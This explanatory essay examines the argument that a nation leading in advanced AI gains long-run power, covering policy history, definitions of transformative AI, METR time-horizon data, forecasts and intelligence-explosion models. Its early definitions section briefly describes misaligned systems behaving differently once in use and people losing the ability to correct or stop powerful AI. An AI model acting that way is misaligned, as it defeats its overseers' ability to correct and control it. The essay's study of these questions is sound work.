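# National leadership in advanced AI and the long-run future: the strategic arguments and their assumptions

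## The argument for leading in AI, stated premise by premise

Many politicians, company executives and strategists believe that the country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) will have an outsized influence on the long-run future. Some add that human survival may depend on which country that is. Most people who hold this view are American and see China as the rival. In public they tend to express it as a slogan about winning a race, but the full argument has several steps, and its critics disagree about which one fails.

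The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the function predicts text, code or images well, and further training then rewards it for useful answers and finished tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says this approach, called deep learning, has turned more data and computing power into steadily better performance for at least a decade. That is why strategists care about compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies need to train and run models. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* also counts the data centres, electrical grids and water systems behind the chips as compute, and says remarkably few actors control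 it all. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas, because they can count chips and ban their export.

Private companies build nearly all of these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are Chinese. Some companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and modify. "The United States leads" therefore means that companies under American jurisdiction have the best models. It doesn't establish how much of those companies' resources the American government can use.

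Two terms from safety research recur throughout the debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is hard because training rewards what a system does, and, as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system may act quite differently once it is in use. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, would be harder to correct than today's tools. Superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks, would be harder still. If people do lose control, it may matter little whose company built the system.

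### The five premises

The full argument for racing runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society match or exceed those of the industrial revolution, is near and may arrive fast.
2. A country can gain a lead in AI and keep it long enough to matter.
3. A lead converts into power over other countries.
4. The leader in question would use that power better than its rival would.
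5. Restraint would leave everyone worse off than racing.

Advocates seldom set out the steps like this. In an early 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz split the American version of the argument into four theses: that some AI technology could give a superpower complete dominance, that it would be good for the United States to get there first, that it could do so soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing is its best option even after rivals react. He observes that people usually argue about the fourth and treat the other three as background. The list above splits his third thesis into the date of the technology, the length of a lead and the usefulness of a lead, because these are separate questions with separate evidence.

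Two of the premises have a mild and a strong reading, and people often confuse them. On the mild reading of premise 3, the leader earns more, sells its standards abroad and fields better weapons. On the strong reading, it gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority for complete world domination. Premise 5 is ambiguous about whether one country holds back or both do. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His claim is about one country holding back alone, but the full argument must also address whether both countries would be worse off if they held back together.

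The argument requires all five premises to be true, so it can be more likely to fail than to hold even when each premise seems likely. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80 per cent, and gives each later premise 80 per cent on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent per premise, it is about 59 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a low probability would not by itself rule out acting on the argument, since a one-in-three chance of losing the future to a hostile power would justify a lot of expense.

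### What follows from fewer than five

Much of what passes for one position is really several, and the more modest ones need much less.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Governments should prepare for upheaval from AI | 1 |
| A country gains when its own AI companies lead | 2, and the mild form of 3 |
| The country in front will soon be able to dominate the others | 1, 2, and the strong form of 3 |
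| Democracies should keep advanced chips from China | 2, 3 and 4 |
| The United States should race to AGI and refuse agreed limits | all five |

The case for restricting chip exports does not depend on premise 5. Someone may want to hold a rival back so that their own side can go slowly without falling behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls on China, and in September 2026 he also called for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capability.

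A strategist who cares only about their own country can drop premise 4, but the remaining premises then give China and the United States equally strong reasons to race. Allied and neutral governments, and anyone asking what would be good for humanity, need the premise because without it they have little reason to care who wins.

One can also accept most of these premises and still oppose racing. Rendall and colleagues say AGI is likely within a few decades on many estimates, and allow that superintelligence might give one state a decisive advantage. But they reject premise 5 because a race could end in the rival's victory, in war, or in AI that nobody controls. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in a report that Mateusz summarises. They argue that the dangers of the race follow from the same two assumptions that motivate it: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive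 military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. A rival that believes the strong form of premise 3 has a reason to strike before the leader finishes, so growing confidence in that premise strengthens both the case for racing and the case against it.

### Three things a lead might be for

A lead might serve to reach the transformation sooner, to shape it, or to survive it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the first two. It promises new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". A cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would also work in Ohio, so if these benefits are the aim, a national lead helps only to the extent that the leader's efforts bring them about sooner.

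Shaping is different because only relative position counts. The same plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. Others are more concerned with values than standards, meaning which political system the most powerful machines will serve.

The third aim is to use a lead as a safety margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government considers safety an important goal, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

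A country cannot use the same lead time for both of these aims. If it is six months ahead, it can either push on as fast as possible or hold back a finished system for up to six months of testing without being overtaken.

Different meanings of victory also lead to opposing policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons has reason to guard its best systems even from third countries, which might leak them. The economic contest is more like a race to secure oil. The two sides in Washington's dispute over chip sales divide along this line, though both want the United States to win. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Anthropic favours restricting China's access to advanced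 chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

### How the argument entered policy

The best-known statement of the argument came from Vladimir Putin, who told students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also included his warning against a monopoly, which people who quote the line tend to leave out. American concern had a more concrete source in the plan China's State Council published that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According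 to Transformer, the American fear of losing a race dates from then.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Until then, the case rested mainly on premise 2 and the mild form of premise 3. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Transformer reports, officials also adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good.

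Those ideas reached a wider public in 2024. Mateusz mainly credits two essays, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's essay proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage and offer the benefits to countries that join it. Late that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation relied on premise 5 and on the assumption that the Chinese government was seeking AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence for that assumption.

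After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US government continued the race, but for different reasons. In its July 2025 plan, the White House said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compared it with the space race. But the plan relies on private companies freed from regulation, and it identifies slow adoption by large organisations, more than any shortage of models, as today's bottleneck. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who holds that view can still want to lead, but has given up premise 1, at least as AGI enthusiasts understand it. Without that premise, there is much less reason to expect the first country to reach some threshold to win everything.

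By 2026 politicians could use the slogan without stating its premises. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, and Senator Jim Banks stated premise 4 when he spoke of "a moral race" (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). In July Trump told an interviewer that whoever was number one would win the race and that he wanted as few guard rails as possible (IANS 2026, *Trump says US must win AI race*). On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump answered on social media within two days, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Ewall-Wice 2026, *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*). On 22 September he rejected "globalist" control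 of the technology (Datoc 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

### Who promoted the race, and how much that matters

An article in Transformer, drawing on a longer academic paper, argues that technology companies did much to spread this story and profited from it. It cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. It also cites Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

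Companies also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the plan that became the 2025 document mention China more than thirty times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. In 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

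The most damaging example dates from 2017, earlier than the others. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the official was right, OpenAI supplied a false claim on which the argument depends, whereas the companies in the other examples used an already popular argument for their own ends.

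AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI companies, because it brings them government patronage. None of this proves that the companies caused the policy. Military officials and members of Congress had their own reasons to worry about China, and some executives surely believe what they say, as Rendall and colleagues and Transformer acknowledge. The companies also disagreed about policy, as the dispute over chips shows.

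A speaker's motive affects how far to trust their testimony, but not whether their conclusion follows from their premises. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese threat with a probability of 95 per cent if the threat were real and 90 per cent if it were not, since the warning is good for business either way. Hearing the warning should then multiply the odds of a real threat by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The warning is very weak evidence for the threat, but it is not evidence against it. A hundred people repeating the warning add no further evidence if they all got it from the same source.

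The discount matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. Companies are the first to see what unreleased models can do, which bears on premises 1 and 2. Rendall and colleagues liken the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. Outsiders can, however, examine for themselves whether power would be safe in American hands or whether two governments could keep an agreement.

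People who want to slow down have interests too. David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman that they should stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic", since they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded work at two of the research institutions that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China.

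## What singularity, transformative AI and superintelligence mean, and when they are expected

Premise 1, that transformative AI is near and may arrive fast, covers several events that could happen decades apart. A minister who expects superintelligence in two years and one who expects a slow industrial revolution both accept some version of the premise, but they should spend their budgets quite differently.

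### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in his 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technical progress, which he wrote seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised this sense in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he argued that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. He dated the singularity to 2045 because, on his projections, the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. His curves are exponential, so they never reach infinity and contain no singularity in the mathematical sense. The year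 2045 marks roughly when he thinks change will become too fast for unaided people to follow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" in 1993 to mean a limit on prediction. He argued that once machines are smarter than people, people's models of the future stop working. Similarly, a chess player who could foresee every move of a stronger opponent would be just as strong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. Taken literally, his definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the racing argument, because the claims that a lead brings power and that one country would use that power better are both predictions about what happens after the singularity.

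In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Some forecasters now write about a "software-only singularity", a version of Good's loop in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more chips.

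### Definitions by effect and by ability

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to avoid arguments about whether a machine thinks like a person. The definition in premise 1 is essentially his, though he also named the agricultural revolution as a yardstick. He gave such AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later noticed that people used "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. They call AI narrowly transformative if it irreversibly changes one field, such as warfare, and transformative if it changes most of the important parts of life, as electricity did. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky meant and what premise 1 requires. So someone who says that AI is already transformative may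 be right about one industry without supporting premise 1. A defence ministry would still have good reason to worry if AI transformed only warfare.

AGI and superintelligence are defined by what machines can do, regardless of their effects on the world. The standard still depends on which humans the machines are compared with. AGI usually has to match skilled humans, but Rendall and colleagues require it to match "the most competent humans", which is harder and would presumably happen later.

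Some awkward cases show how far the definitions can diverge.

| Case | AGI or superintelligence? | Transformative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI proves famous theorems but cannot run a factory | Neither | Only if its theorems change the economy |
| Specialised AI tools remake industry over sixty years | Neither | Yes |
| A superintelligence exists, but governments barely use it | Both | Depends on the definition |

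The theorem-prover is not far from what exists today. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that top its index of general capability. The definition of AGI covers cognitive tasks, so a system that can't run a factory doesn't fail it for lack of robot arms, but does fail if it can't schedule production or deal with a late supplier. Such an uneven system could still matter a great deal to a national strategy. If AI research were among the few things it did superbly, it might start Good's loop without ever being AGI.

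During much of the Industrial Revolution, British output per head grew by less than 1 per cent a year. If AI changes the economy as gradually, through thousands of specialised tools, it will still be transformative, but there will be no single endpoint for one country to reach first. Evidence that AI will transform the economy is therefore not necessarily evidence that countries are in a race.

The two definitions based on effects disagree about a superintelligence that nobody uses. Karnofsky's excludes it because he requires that transformative change actually happen. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's includes it because they count technology with the potential to cause such change. The case is more plausible than it sounds because, as sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out, even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A government that hosts a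 superintelligence but barely uses it gains little power, and a rival that steals a copy and uses it more could gain more.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon is not a forecast or a measure of how long a model can work alone. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

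METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the model six attempts at each task. Then it fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the human time grows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks.

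*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes about 2.6 more doublings, which would take nine to ten months at the recent pace or about eighteen months at the old one. The original trend had pointed to models reaching month-long tasks in 2030.

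The growth rate is much more solid than the individual horizons. A METR (2026) note by one of the measure's main authors gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) disclosed the same month that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

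Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units the way temperature has degrees Celsius, so a doubled time horizon needn't mean doubled ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so this can't explain why they have grown so quickly since.

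A bigger limitation is that the tasks are mostly self-contained computing problems with answers that a program can check. METR's author says horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. None of the tasks involved working with other people, which most months-long projects do, so he considers it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. In its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they rated newer models' attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

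Time horizons look far shorter in AI laboratories' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on their own work with an extrapolation of METR's trend, using an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolation gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. The extrapolated figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

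One reply, which Naam lists himself, is that employees may give models some impossible tasks. If 15 per cent are impossible, a model must succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to succeed on 80 per cent overall. With β at 1, that cuts the 80 per cent horizon by 75 per cent, but the 50 per cent horizon by only 30 per cent. So part of the gap may come from the high success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, which suggests a roughly tenfold gap at the 50 per cent level.

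A constant tenfold gap would delay the dates by only a year at the current pace, since it amounts to 3.3 doublings, and a hundredfold gap would delay them by two years. Slower growth on real work would delay them much more, and Naam argues that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's trend are badly wrong, but four months at one company is limited evidence. The success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March.

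### Current forecasts

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would meet even the strict definition of AGI, though superintelligence requires a wider margin over top experts.

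The forecasters' methods roughly agree. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, and a fuller model gives a median of February 2027. But much of the evidence comes from one company, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The largest single influence on the forecasts was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Even the forecasters' most aggressive earlier model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much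 of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The forecaster Tom Davidson took the same assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent one (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal says superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, but he doesn't assume they will.

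The large survey that people still quote is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference shows that such answers depend heavily on wording.

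Forecasters have since erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. Readers also mistook the scenario's title for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but that it would more likely than not come later.

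In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to her original number, although the tasks had become harder by then.

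### What the date changes

An investment prepares a country for advanced AI only if it produces results before that AI arrives. If advanced AI is two years away, a government can still direct existing chips to its own companies, deny them to rivals, build data centres and protect laboratories from theft. But it can do little to change where the world makes its chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production only at the end of 2024. Investment in schools takes even longer to produce results, since a child who starts this year might finish a doctorate in the late 2040s.

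If transformative AI is twenty years away, education, industrial capacity, electricity grids and competent public institutions will matter much more than this year's chips, which will be obsolete by then. The timeline also changes which advantage in talent matters. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers while China trains close to half of the world's top tier. Where those researchers work now matters most over two years, so visas matter more than universities, but training them is the more durable advantage over twenty.

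Some policies may help if superintelligence arrives soon but do harm if it arrives later. Export controls deprive a rival of computing power at once, but over a decade or two they also push it to build its own chip industry. A strategist can ignore that second effect if they expect superintelligence in 2028, but not if they expect it in 2045. According to Segal, middle powers such as the European Union, India and Japan hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Their strategy depends on a long timeline, and Segal warns that they might never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

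A government that expects the transformation too early may neglect its schools and factories, skip safety tests to save months, and frighten its rival into an unplanned race. When the predicted date passes, it will also have more trouble convincing people of the next warning. If it expects the transformation too late, it may leave its laboratories poorly guarded when security matters most. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, and nobody can take back stolen weights. The government may also start diplomacy too late. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years to produce an agreement, longer than the shortest forecasts now allow.

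Different parts of the strategy can follow different dates. AI could surpass the best human researchers in 2027 and still take until the 2040s to remake the economy. In that case, laboratories would need protection now, and children starting school this year would still need a good education. Even the AI Futures Project's probability of 35 to 65 per cent leaves a large chance of a later arrival, which is a reason to continue some long-term investments.

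## Whether AI that improves AI would cause an intelligence explosion

The main reason to expect transformative AI to arrive fast is I. J. Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. But the loop continues only if each new machine can find further improvements worth making, which Good took for granted. A machine might be twice as clever as its designers but face a next improvement that is four times as hard to find.

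The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
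3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. Chalmers also took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept his whole argument and still see no reason for a race this decade.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution, an unintelligent process, produced human intelligence. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as programming, they can then build AI+. Copying a human brain into a computer might not be such a method.

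The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10 per cent gain then leads to another gain of at least 10 per cent, and so on. If each gain were only half the size of the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), intelligence would rise by only about 21 per cent in total, even if the series never ended. His evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what they design.

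### The growth equation

Let A be a number that measures AI capability. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from a common model of the loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = cA^k

Here c sets the pace, and k sets how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. The relative growth rate is cA^(k−1). If k is below 1, that rate falls as A rises. If k is 1, the rate stays at c and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows all three cases with A = 1 at the start and c = 1 per year.

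| k | Relative growth | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | Speeds up | 4 | 400 |

For k = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is time in years, and it becomes infinite at t = 2. The first doubling takes seven months. Each later doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months.

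No real process could follow this curve to the end. A week before it reached infinity, the next doubling would have to take two days, which is too short to design, train and test a frontier model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. He suggests that growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data or intelligence itself. The equation could still describe most of the growth well. The practical questions are whether k stays above 1 for long enough and how far above human ability the limit is.

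### Ord's generation time

Ord's own objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real loop goes in steps, because someone has to finish one system before using it to build the next. He calls the length of one step the generation time. If a step can never take less than, say, a month, then at most 24 steps fit into two years, and 24 finite gains can't add up to infinity. He proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

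The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they take two years to double computer speed. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks real generation times will stop shrinking long before that. AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements.

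On the path Ord finds plausible, progress speeds up while AI takes over the research, settles into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and levels off at some ceiling. A defender of Good can accept all of this without giving up Good's argument. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade's progress every year. Davidson had also considered in 2025 whether having to retrain each model from scratch would prevent a software intelligence explosion, and concluded that it would slow one but not necessarily prevent it.

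Ord's result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to detect an explosion early. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, it would seem to be heading for infinity, but it might not be. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire course, so no finite series of measurements can show whether it will. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, so that regulators could at least watch for signs that those times were collapsing.

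### Three loops and their bottlenecks

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which run on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to learn to make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the machinery that supplies them. The software loop has the shortest delays and the production loop the longest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the two hardware loops could still produce an explosion if software alone did not. They also expect a software explosion to concentrate power most, possibly in one company, while an explosion that needed factories would spread power among the firms and countries that own the factories.

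Harder ideas are one obstacle to the software loop. Economists usually assume that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work. Ord shows how both effects enter the growth equation when A measures the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips is fixed:

k = 1 + λ − β

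Here λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so a higher λ raises the exponent k. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. With the illustrative values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, k is 1.3 and software progress explodes.

Experiments are another obstacle, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Suppose experiments and research labour matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by a factor of only √2, which halves the effective λ to 0.35. That makes k 0.95, so the same process slows down. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely enough to rule out either outcome.

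Ajeya Cotra makes a related calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), starting from METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. Part of that progress comes from using more chips to train models, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, although they may be poor judges of it. If Cotra is right, bottlenecks already cancel out most of the benefit, since a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress.

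Physical tests slow mainly the two hardware loops. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for a factory or laboratory, infinitely fast thinking can make it at most ten times faster. AI could reduce the waiting by simulating some tests and choosing the others better, but a chipmaker still has to test a new process in the factory.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that self-improving machines would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Their intelligence would also have to grow at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than people. He considers the claim that this would happen extraordinary and in need of equally strong evidence. He thinks Chalmers's comparison with Turing shows at most that early gains might be large.

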